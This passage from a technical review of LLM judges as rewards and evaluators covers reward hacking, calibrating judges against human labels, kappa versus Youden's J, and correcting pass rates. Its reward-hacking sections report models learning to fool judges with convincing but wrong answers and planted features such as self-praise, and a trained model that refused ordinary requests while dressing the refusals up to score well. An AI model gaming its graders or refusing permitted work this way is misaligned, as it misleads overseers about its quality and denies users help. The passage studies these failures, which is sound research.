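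*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a real case close to the running example. Zhou trained a small Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems, using the model's own verdicts on its answers as the reward, and measured true accuracy against known solutions that played no part in the training. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%. The share of wrong answers that the judge passed rose from 65% to 91%, and J fell from 0.31 to 0.06. When Zhou used the same training method but rewarded correct answers directly, the judge's scores did not inflate and accuracy rose by about three points.

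Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by suppressing the model's step-by-step reasoning. Only wrong answers can earn undeserved passes, so the raw score can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. With normal reasoning, when the model was right about 84% of the time, the gap between raw score and accuracy after training was only 9 points. Systems that are often wrong therefore have the most room for this kind of inflation.

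In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted biases in a judge to study which ones training finds. They added a bonus to the judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings the model learned to produce the rewarded feature, and its score without the bonus levelled off or fell. This began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run, so a short trial run may end before the problem appears. It tended to begin earlier when the feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Training with the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bonus raised it to 47.4.

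More accurate judges are harder to exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b grading its answers against a rubric. Three frontier models from different developers also graded the answers but did not influence training. At regular intervals, the team took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that all three outside judges rejected. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini but stayed between 15% and 21% with gpt-oss-120b.

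Sometimes the rubric is the problem. After medical training with gpt-oss-120b, the outside judges preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded an answer for including something, so adding material easily gained points. Correcting for the judge's error rates would not solve this, because a judge can apply an incomplete rubric correctly and still reward worse answers.

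### Agreement before training did not predict the outcome

One way to choose a judge to train against is to measure each candidate's agreement with a trusted reference and pick the one that scores highest. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested how well this works in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, published in March 2026.

The reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to act as judges, using about 164,000 examples. The non-reasoning judges learned to give a rating directly. The reasoning judges learned to imitate the reference judge's written reasoning before giving a rating, and were then trained further with reinforcement learning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training small models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families.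 The reference judge rated the trained models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

With the non-reasoning judges, most of the trained models eventually received the maximum rating of 9 from the judge used in training. Their ratings from the reference judge rose at first and then fell badly. Larger judges delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but none prevented it. Penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point didn't prevent it either.

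With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the reference judge's ratings kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after 700 to 1,000 training steps. But a Llama-3.1-8B model trained this way declined ordinary requests and surrounded its refusals with text that presented them as the right response, consistently across the 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The judge's instructions already warned about outputs written to score highly, and adding more specific warnings did not help.

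The same outputs also scored well with a judge from outside the experiment. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. The Llama model won about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85%) and just behind OpenAI's o3 (92%). It scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts, but another Llama model, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86%, almost level with o3. Models trained from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 did not reproduce the creative-writing result, so the starting model probably mattered.

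Liu and colleagues had measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge before training, on 738 answers. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and which they report on a scale where 100 is perfect:

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement before training | Reference judge's ratings during training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning | 87.8 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-14B, non-reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | rose, then fell |
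| Qwen3-8B, reasoning, no imitation stage | 86.0 | rose, then fell |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 85.9 | kept rising |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 89.3 | kept rising |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those that failed, and the one with the lowest was among those that seemed to succeed. Even rising scores from the reference are not evidence of better answers, because the reference was itself a model and gave high ratings to outputs that were useless to the user. The judges that imitated its reasoning probably learned its weaknesses along with its standards.

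Agreement may not reveal these weaknesses because it depends on the outputs in the sample. Suppose a judge always passes a certain kind of bad output, which makes up one in 1,000 outputs before training. A random calibration set of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none, so the measured specificity would probably be unaffected. Training can then turn that kind into most of what the system writes.

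Large differences in agreement still matter. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the outside judges on 83% of medical criteria and gpt-oss-120b on 92%, and GPT-4o-mini was much easier to exploit. Measuring agreement can rule out a poor judge, but it can't show that a good one will resist exploitation when a model is trained against it.

A judge's accuracy may also matter less than how finely it grades. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. Training with ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, it did so in 7 of 8, even though ratings made that judge less accurate in all four settings tested. Ratings can separate two answers that would both receive "true", which gives the model more to learn from.

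### The case for judges as rewards

People can't grade open-ended work as fast as training requires. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, a full training run needed scores for more than a million outputs. Wahi calls LLM judges "the only scalable option for semantic evaluation" despite their failures.

Optimising against a judge can also produce real improvements. Zhang and colleagues had models write several answers to each medical or science question, let a judge choose one, and scored the choice with a separate grader, gpt-oss-120b. The chosen answers beat a single ordinary answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 points with 40. Some of the gain may come from preferences the judge and grader share, particularly where the judge was gpt-oss-20b, which is from the same model family as the grader. But choosing among a fixed model's answers leaves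 less room to exploit the judge than training does, and a gain this large is unlikely to be all bias.

Training results are also encouraging when the judge is strong. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with gpt-oss-120b as the judge kept improving on HealthBench until the end. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. So developers have good reason to use judges as rewards, provided they check the results with something that training cannot influence.

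### Safeguards during optimisation

Developers can keep one judge out of training and selection and have it re-grade the system's outputs at intervals. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used a stronger model this way every 20 training steps. The separate judge should come from a different developer than the training judge. A fixed difference between the two judges' scores may only mean that one is more lenient, but a growing difference suggests that the system is learning the training judge's errors. The separate judge can also show when to stop optimising. In the GPT-4o-mini runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the training judge's scores were still at or near their highest at the end, while the outside judges' scores had peaked much earlier.

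As with panels, this safeguard is weaker when the judges share mistakes. After the training in Zhou's experiment, a panel of judges from three model families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to pass an answer. The outputs in the study by Liu and colleagues persuaded both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. If a team uses the separate judge to choose between checkpoints, that judge becomes part of the optimisation, and the team needs another one for the final check.

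For tasks with a definite answer, the judge can solve the problem before it considers the system's answer. Zhou found that this reduced the pass rate for wrong answers from 72% to 1%. The method requires a judge that can solve the problem, and it is harder to apply to essays or advice, where many different answers can be good.

Rewriting the judge's instructions is a less dependable fix. Four rounds of changes to the rubric did not bring Wahi's code judge closer to the reference ratings. Asking for reasons before the rating rather than after raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of only five of the 54 directories. Zhang and colleagues found that asking for reasons after the rating worked better in most of their settings, so developers should test the order with their own judge.

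Simple mechanical checks can catch many harness faults before they affect a score. If the harness cannot read a judge's reply, it should report an error rather than fill in a default rating. Wahi's system also limits how much a prompt can change in one round, rejects instructions to read files or run commands, and confirms that the output format is unchanged. Each test set can include a case that is impossible to pass without a leak, so that a perfect score reveals one.

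Over about 50 rounds, these and related checks stopped or reversed 13 changes. Six were prompts that an LLM reviewer had approved but that lowered the pass rate when the system ran, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. Wahi also keeps some test cases hidden from the rewriting program, which helps to detect memorised answers. But hidden cases can't reveal a bias in the judge that grades them, because a preamble full of terms that the judge scores highly would raise the score on those cases too.

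After optimisation, people should label a random sample of the new system's outputs, on questions not used in the tuning. The old calibration set can't replace this sample because it contains the old system's outputs. In the running example, it would still show the judge passing 30% of incorrect outputs. A fresh sample of 200 would contain about 100 incorrect outputs, and the judge would pass about 50 of them. That is a rate of 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%, which is enough to show that the old rate no longer holds. The same labels would put accuracy near 50%, with no sign of the ten-point gain.

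People should also read some of the highest-scoring outputs, separately from the random sample, because exploitation is most likely to appear there. If the team uses any of these labels to choose or improve the system, it will need new labels for the next check.

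## Checking the judge against human labels

A judge's measured error rates depend on its calibration set. If the set holds the wrong outputs, or the raters could see the judge's verdicts, every agreement statistic calculated from it will be misleading.

### Choosing the outputs and the raters

The calibration set should be a random sample of the outputs that the published score will describe, because the same judge can do much better on one system's outputs than on another's. When Gemma 4 31B graded answers to biology questions, Fiedler measured a J of 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of medical concept validation in which Claude Opus 4.6's kappa with human annotators was 0.78 on unaltered concepts and 0.24 on altered ones. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that people often assume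 earlier studies have validated a judge and don't check it again on a new task.

Raters shouldn't see the judge's verdict. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers labelled quotes with or without suggestions from a language model. Seeing the suggestions increased the overlap between their labels and the model's by about 40% or more. Suppose that raters in the running example adopt the judge's verdict in one in five of the cases where they would otherwise disagree. Agreement rises from 80% to 84% and J from 0.60 to 0.67, although the judge is no better.

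Some evidence suggests the effect can be small. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 texts. Agreement fell only slightly when they worked without seeing the model's labels, and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to showing them. That is a reasonable choice for producing training data cheaply. But a calibration set is meant to find the judge's mistakes, and 40 texts are too few to rule out a bias that would hide them.

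At least two people should grade each output separately, and the team should decide in advance how to settle disagreements. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label 200 agent runs in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their instructions, and took the majority verdict. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, a study of chatbots' replies to users with psychosis, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) had two raters grade every reply alone, then discuss the ones where they differed and agree on a label. Voting is quicker, but discussion can catch something that one rater overlooked, although the more confident rater may simply win. Either way, the team should keep each person's original labels so it can calculate how often they disagreed.

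Some outputs have two equally defensible verdicts. If each output has only one human label, the judge is scored as wrong when it chooses the other verdict. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses this problem and notes that each agreement metric suits only certain ways of combining raters' verdicts. A simple precaution is to let raters mark outputs with two defensible verdicts and to calculate the judge's error rates with and without them.

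A team can't use the same labels to tune the judge and to measure it. If a team uses some outputs to rewrite the judge's prompt, provide examples in it, or set a passing threshold, the judge will look better on those outputs than on new ones. This probably happened with Wahi's code judge. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a pilot set for tuning that mixes a random sample with deliberately hard cases. Hard cases help find weaknesses, but a hand-picked set can't show how often those weaknesses matter, so the calibration set needs its own random sample.

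### How many correct and incorrect outputs

Lee and colleagues estimate sensitivity from the correct outputs in the calibration set and specificity from the incorrect ones, so the size of each group matters more than the total. The table shows 95% intervals for the judge in the running example, with 200 labels split between the two groups in four different ways. The intervals use Wilson's method, which is more reliable than the usual formula when a group is small.

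| Correct / incorrect outputs | Sensitivity (0.90) | Specificity (0.70) | J (0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 100 | 0.83 to 0.94 | 0.60 to 0.78 | 0.48 to 0.69 |
| 150 / 50 | 0.84 to 0.94 | 0.56 to 0.81 | 0.45 to 0.72 |
| 180 / 20 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.48 to 0.85 | 0.37 to 0.76 |
| 190 / 10 | 0.85 to 0.94 | 0.40 to 0.89 | 0.29 to 0.80 |

If 200 labeled outputs are split into 190 correct and 10 incorrect instead of 100 of each, the estimate of sensitivity hardly improves and the estimate of specificity becomes nearly useless. A team that samples at random from a good system will get a split like this. If 95% of outputs are correct, a random sample of 200 contains about ten incorrect ones, and finding 100 would take about 2,000 labels.

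### Oversampling rare failures

A team can find incorrect outputs faster by sampling more heavily where they are likely to be, provided it records how it sampled. Suppose 1,900 of 2,000 outputs are correct, and the judge from the running example passes 1,740 and fails 260. The team labels 100 outputs from each group and finds about 27 incorrect ones among the fails and two among the passes. That is nearly three times as many as a random sample of 200 would contain.

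If the team then counts all 200 labels equally, it will calculate a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 93%, instead of the true 90% and 70%, because the sample contains far too many outputs that the judge failed. The team can correct this by weighting each label by the number of outputs it represents, which is 17.4 for a pass (1,740 divided by 100) and 2.6 for a fail.

Weighting removes the distortion, but the specificity estimate still depends on a few labels. If one of the 100 passed outputs is incorrect, the estimate is 80%, and if three are, it is 57%. Sampling by the judge's verdict mainly finds incorrect outputs that the judge caught, while the uncertainty is in how many it missed.

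Selecting outputs by some other sign of trouble, such as a user complaint or a difficult topic, can find more of the failures that the judge missed. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) groups outputs by the confidence that the system reported, samples at random within each group and weights the groups by their share of all outputs. The reported confidence doesn't have to be accurate, only to separate outputs with different error rates. If it doesn't separate them, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, similarly suggests collecting more human ratings for the kinds of output where the judge predicts people's ratings poorly. Finding the allocation that gives the narrowest interval around a corrected score takes a further calculation.

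When drawing the sample, the team should record each output's group and chance of selection. The same weights apply to percent agreement, kappa, sensitivity and specificity, and the team can't reconstruct those weights from the labels alone.

### Raters who change their criteria

People often don't know exactly what they want from an output until they have seen several. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine programmers used EvalGen, a tool that builds automatic checks from a person's grades. Their task included judging whether a language model had extracted the right names from tweets. Two first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of fault. One participant twice failed an output that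 seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

The paper calls this criteria drift. It can make a judge look inaccurate when the labels are the problem. If the raters relax a rule halfway through, a judge that follows the relaxed rule will appear to pass bad outputs in the first half of the set, and its measured specificity will be too low.

Nine people and one tool are a small basis for a conclusion, but others have seen the same thing. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that domain experts and lay users both revised their criteria after reading outputs. It also questions whether these changes are improvements, since people may just be reacting to the particular outputs they saw. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) treats discovering criteria while grading as normal and presents a scoring tool built around it.

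Raters will probably change their minds, so it is best if they do so before the labels count. One EvalGen participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Reese and colleagues tried out their seven safety criteria on replies to three prompts, rewrote the definitions that raters had applied inconsistently, and then used 16 other prompts for the study. If the criteria still change after the main grading has begun, the raters have to regrade the earlier outputs. A random grading order stops any remaining drift from affecting one system more than another. To measure drift, the team can slip about 30 of the first outputs back in at the end and count how many verdicts change.

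### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of outputs on which the judge and the people give the same verdict, 80% in the running example. Some of that would happen by chance. The judge passes 60% of outputs and people pass 50%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, both would pass 30% of outputs and both would fail 20%, so they would agree on half. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the judge covers:

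kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. Li and colleagues report nearly the same figures for DeepSeek-V3 in a study of healthcare dialogues and discharge summaries, with an agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Those figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.51, which is about what two evenly used verdicts would produce. A 20-point gap between agreement and kappa is therefore ordinary, although Li and colleagues use theirs to show how far kappa can fall when one rating dominates.

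The gap becomes much larger when nearly all outputs are correct. The next table keeps the example judge's sensitivity at 0.90 and specificity at 0.70 and changes only the share of correct outputs. The last row instead shows a judge that passes everything.

| Share of outputs that are correct | Agreement | Kappa | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 85% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 88% | 0.47 | 0.60 |
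| 95% | 89% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 95%, judge passes everything | 95% | 0 | 0 |

If 95% of the outputs in a calibration set of 200 are correct, the judge passes 171 of the 190 correct outputs and fails seven of the ten incorrect ones. It agrees with people on 178 of the 200, or 89%. The judge passes 87% of outputs and people pass 95%, so they would agree on 83.3% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.89 − 0.833) / (1 − 0.833), or 0.34. A judge that passed every output would agree with people more often, on 95% of outputs, but its scores would give no information about which outputs are good.

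A short piece of algebra links kappa to J:

observed agreement − chance agreement = 2 × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) × J

As accuracy approaches 100%, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero whatever the value of J. A low kappa can therefore come from a poor judge or from a set of outputs that are nearly all correct. The verbal labels that many papers attach to kappa don't account for this. On the most common scale, the agreement of the judge in the running example is "moderate" when half the outputs are correct and "slight" when 99% are.

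Pairs of human raters can also have high agreement and low kappa. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), three experts agreed 99.0% of the time on one question, where 99.3% of their labels fell in one category, and their average kappa was 0.17. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports 98% agreement with a kappa of zero. One rater said yes to all 100 items and the other to 98, so the first rater's labels contained no information about the second's.

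Prevalence doesn't excuse every low kappa, however. Do and colleagues compared three LLM judges with the majority labels on their 200 agent runs:

| Judge | Reading the right files | Following instructions | Leaving the environment intact | Avoiding excessive resource use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.85 | 0.37 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

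They attribute the near-zero values mainly to rare violations in the last two columns, which is part of the explanation. If people found two violations in 200 runs and the judge flagged two different runs, agreement would be 98% and kappa −0.01. But rarity can only pull kappa towards zero. As the equation shows, kappa is negative only when J is negative, which means the judge flagged true violations no more often than everything else. With so few violations that could be bad luck, but it isn't evidence that the judge works. Rarity also doesn't explain the first column, where two of the three judges scored close to zero even though agents commonly read the wrong files.

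Gwet's AC1 calculates chance agreement differently and doesn't drop sharply when one label dominates. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* uses it as the main measure of agreement between its experts. When used to check a judge, however, AC1 can be too high for one that always gives the dominant label. If 95% of answers are correct, AC1 is 0.87 for the judge in the running example and 0.95 for the judge that passes everything.

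### Balanced accuracy or kappa

In *Balanced Accuracy*, a position paper mostly by researchers at Meta, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue that teams should choose pass-or-fail judges by J. They prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, because people are used to reading scores between 0 and 1. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it contains the same information as J. For the judge in the running example, it is 0.80 in every row of the table above.

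Their main argument for J is that a judge with a higher J preserves more of a true difference between two systems. J also doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is in the calibration set, or on which verdict is called positive. Precision, the share of flagged outputs that deserved the flag, depends on both, and so does F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases caught and leaves out the outputs that the judge correctly left unflagged.

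In one example from Collot and colleagues, 8.3% of outputs violate a policy. Judge A flags 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other outputs, while Judge B flags 57% and clears 92%. B agrees with the labels more often (90% against 85%) and has the better F1, but A has the higher Youden's J (0.61 against 0.49). Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, where the best judge was the one that ranked five systems most accurately. Selecting by balanced accuracy found that judge 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain agreement and 62% for F1.

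The simulation didn't include kappa, so the case against it is theoretical. Kappa measures consistency between two raters, whereas a judge needs to be accurate against a known truth. Kappa also falls when one class is rare.

A judge with a higher J can be worse even for comparing systems, because false alarms add noise. In another of the paper's examples, a fifth of outputs have a fault. Judge A catches 25% of the faults and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, and Judge B catches 20% with no false alarms. Balanced accuracy favours A, whose J is 0.225, over B, whose J is 0.20. The number of outputs needed to detect a small difference between systems is proportional to p × (1 − p) / J², where p is the share of outputs the judge flags. This expression equals 1.29 for A and 0.96 for B, so A needs about a third more outputs. Collot and colleagues do advise readers to look at the full table of errors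 as well as the single number.

Kappa has two advantages. First, human labels are often the opinions of a few people rather than a known truth, as on questions of tone, safety or usefulness. Kappa treats the judge as one more rater, so its value can be compared with the kappa between two people. Second, kappa depends on prevalence, which matters to anyone who acts on individual verdicts. When 95% of outputs are correct, the judge in the running example fails 26 of 200, but only seven of those are incorrect. J is still 0.60, while the drop in kappa to 0.34 gives some warning.

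For a published pass rate, J and the sensitivity and specificity behind it matter more than kappa, because they measure the judge errors that distort the score. Kappa is useful for comparing the judge with people on the same outputs, but a kappa from one study is a poor guide to a judge in another study with a different share of correct outputs.

### Ratings on a scale

Ordinary kappa counts all disagreements equally, so a rating of 3 instead of 4 is as bad as a 0 instead of 4. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily, usually by the square of the distance between the grades. Suppose people and a judge each use five grades equally often, give the same grade to 60% of outputs, and differ by exactly one grade on the rest. Ordinary kappa is then 0.50, and quadratic weighted kappa is 0.90.

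Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, including when some of them skipped some outputs:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

The user chooses how alpha measures disagreement, for example by whether two labels differ at all or by how far apart they are on the scale. For two graders giving pass-or-fail verdicts, alpha is close to kappa and has the same problem with prevalence. The judge in the running example has an alpha of 0.60 when half the outputs are correct and 0.33 when 95% are.

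Weighted and unweighted kappa for the same judge can support different conclusions. In *RECITE*, Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026) had GPT-4o grade proposed revisions to the rules on who may join a clinical trial. Ten experts graded 160 of the same items. For scores from 0 to 4, weighted kappa between the judge and the experts was 0.694. For a direct question about whether the revision was acceptable, kappa was 0.292, with a much larger spread. Ro and Abbasi-Asl made the 0-to-4 score their main result, arguing that a yes-or-no answer discards partial agreement.

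That is sensible if they want to publish the average score, but it doesn't make the yes-or-no verdicts any more reliable. Part of the difference is because weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. The choice greatly changes the reported result. When the judge graded revisions written by GPT-4o itself, it called 20% of them acceptable but gave 75% a score of 3 or 4, where 3 means largely equivalent to the target. Agreement on the scale therefore doesn't show that a pass rate is reliable. Checking that requires labels for the pass-or-fail decision itself.

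Correlation measures whether the judge's ratings rise and fall with people's. It ignores a constant offset, so a judge that rates every output one point too low has a perfect correlation but never gives the right rating. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1, with a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45.

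Han and colleagues found a smaller version of the problem in real judges when they compared 54 models with three human annotators on 1,994 answers. Of the 36 models whose correlation with the average human score was at least 0.80, nine fell short of the range of human agreement when agreement was measured with kappa.

Correlation is enough when a score will only be used to rank outputs. For an average rating, the most informative figure is the judge's mean minus the human raters' mean on the same outputs. This difference estimates the bias in the published average, which none of the agreement statistics measures directly.

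Agreement, kappa and correlation are not interchangeable across studies either. Li and colleagues found a median agreement of 0.83 in 13 healthcare studies, a median kappa of 0.78 in 10 and a median correlation of 0.69 in 13. The groups of studies differ, so these figures don't show that judges in healthcare are better at agreeing with human labels than at ranking.

### Paired choices

Percent agreement is less misleading for paired choices. If the team puts the two answers in random order, the better answer comes first about half the time, and a judge that guesses or always picks the first answer will agree with people on about 50% of pairs. Collot and colleagues accept percent agreement here for that reason. Ties add a third verdict that may be rare or common, so the team should report how often people and the judge each used it.

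Random order doesn't protect against a judge that favours one system. Suppose people prefer system A's answer in 90% of pairs. A judge that recognises A's style and always chooses A will agree with them 90% of the time. The remedy is to treat "A is better" as the verdict and calculate the judge's agreement rate separately for pairs where people preferred A and pairs where they preferred B. This judge is right on all of the first group and none of the second, so its J is 0.

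### Comparing the judge with people

A judge's agreement with human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other on the same task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, reports both. Its judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The gap is wider in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, where two people sorting moral verdicts into categories had a kappa of 0.588, and a model doing the same task had an average kappa of 0.411 with them. A kappa near 0.6 would look mediocre for checking arithmetic, but it may be about the most anyone can expect on a task like this one.

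*EUDAIMONIA* calculated its human figure from 90 comparisons, which gives a margin of about six points either way. The judge could therefore be as good as the annotators or noticeably worse.

Agreement between people and agreement between the judge and people also need to be measured in the same way. Many studies measure how often individual people agree with each other, then compare the judge with a majority vote, which is easier to match because voting removes some individual mistakes. Suppose three raters each give the right verdict 85% of the time, with independent errors, on a set where half the outputs are correct. Any two of them agree on about 75% of outputs. A judge that is also right 85% of the time agrees with their majority on about 81%, so it appears more accurate than the individual raters even though it isn't.

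*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured this effect across a set of annotation studies. Comparing the models with the coders' majority vote instead of with individual coders raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average, though the models' labels did not change. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that when raters disagree, pooling their labels often makes judges of code summaries and similar texts appear to match or surpass people. A fair test holds out one rater, then compares that rater's labels and the judge's labels with those of the other raters. Han and colleagues instead avoid pooling by averaging the judge's kappa with each annotator and comparing the result with the annotators' kappa with one another, which was 0.801.

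The choice of reference can also make a judge look much worse. Li and colleagues cite a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%, and researchers could honestly report either number.

A judge can agree fairly well with people and still give biased scores. Suppose a second person grades the 200 outputs in the running example, wrongly failing 20 of the correct ones and wrongly passing 20 of the incorrect ones. That person matches the human labels as well as the judge does, with 80% agreement, a kappa of 0.60 and a J of 0.60. The person's errors cancel, so they pass half the outputs, which is the right share. The judge passes 60% because it wrongly passes 30 outputs and wrongly fails only ten. People's errors often partly cancel, but a model's may nearly all go in one direction.

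In an extreme case from *Beyond Consensus*, 14 lenient judges of programming feedback unanimously recognised about 58% of the valid items. They unanimously caught only 2% of the invalid items and unanimously missed 26%. Agreement among judges therefore can't replace agreement with human labels, because every judge can be wrong about the same item.

Human raters and the judge can make the same mistake, and their mistake will count as agreement in the calibration set. Suppose ten of the 90 outputs that both passed in the running example contain a plausible falsehood that nobody noticed. The judge has then passed 40 of 110 incorrect outputs, not 30 of 100, and its specificity is 0.64 instead of 0.70. No statistic calculated from those labels can reveal the difference. To look for such errors, a team can mix in some outputs with faults that it planted or found by checking the facts separately,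 and have the raters and the judge grade them without warning. The team leaves these outputs out of the error-rate estimates. If the raters miss many of the faults too, they need more time, better reference material or more expertise before their labels can serve as a standard.

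## Correcting one system's score and stating the uncertainty

The human labels used to measure a judge's errors can also be used to correct the score for those errors. Researchers disagree about which of several correction methods is best. In the running example, one method gives an interval about 70% wider than another from the same 200 labels.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The expected raw score is p = J × accuracy + (1 − specificity). Subtracting the last term from both sides and dividing by J gives

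accuracy = (p + specificity − 1) / J

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges, using the raw score for p and estimates of specificity and J from the calibration set. In the running example, (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60 is 0.50, so the corrected score is 50%.

The raw score is 30 points above what this judge gives a system that is always wrong. The judge's score rises 0.6 points for each point of accuracy, so 30 points corresponds to an accuracy of 50%.

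The formula has no solution when J is zero, and it can return impossible values. For example, a raw score of 25% from this judge would give −8%. The code from Lee and colleagues reports a negative result as 0%, but a value far outside the possible range suggests that the error rates don't apply to the outputs being scored.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The corrected score depends on three estimates: the raw score, the specificity and the sensitivity. The delta method, a standard approximation, treats the formula as a straight line near the estimate and adds up the effects of the three sampling errors:

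variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − accuracy)² × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀ + accuracy² × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs in the calibration set. For the running example, the three terms in the square brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
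| Raw score, from 2,000 test outputs | 0.000120 | 14% |
| Specificity, from 100 incorrect outputs | 0.000525 | 60% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct outputs | 0.000225 | 26% |

The terms add up to 0.00087. Dividing by J², or 0.36, gives a variance of 0.0024 and a standard error of 4.9 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.6 points, either way. The correction therefore changes the raw score of 60% ± 2 points to 50% ± about 10 points.

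As the table shows, extra money is better spent on human labels than on judge grading. Doubling the human labels to 400 would narrow the interval from ±9.6 to ±7.3 points, while increasing the judge-graded outputs from 2,000 to 20,000 would narrow it only to ±9.0.

### The adjusted interval

The simple interval is unreliable when counts are small. If a judge caught all ten incorrect outputs in a calibration set, the formula would treat its specificity as exactly 1, with no uncertainty.

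Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that Lang and Reiczigel developed for disease surveys. It adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each error rate, and about two passes and two fails to the judge's verdicts on the test outputs. The corrected score and its variance are then recalculated from the adjusted figures. Finally, the centre of the interval moves by

2 × 1.96² × [accuracy × sensitivity(1 − sensitivity)/m₁ − (1 − accuracy) × specificity(1 − specificity)/m₀]

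In the running example, sensitivity becomes 91/102 and specificity 71/102. The corrected score is then 50.3%, the shift is −0.4 points and the half-width is 9.8, so the interval runs from 40.0% to 59.7%, compared with 40.4% to 59.6% for the simple interval. With 100 labels of each kind the adjustment hardly matters, but it does no harm, and it helps when counts are small, as they often are when failures are rare.

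### Dividing the labels between correct and incorrect outputs

For a fixed number of labels, some mixes of correct and incorrect outputs give a shorter interval than others. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a pilot of, for example, ten outputs of each kind. The pilot gives rough error rates, again with one success and one failure added to each. The number of correct outputs to include is then

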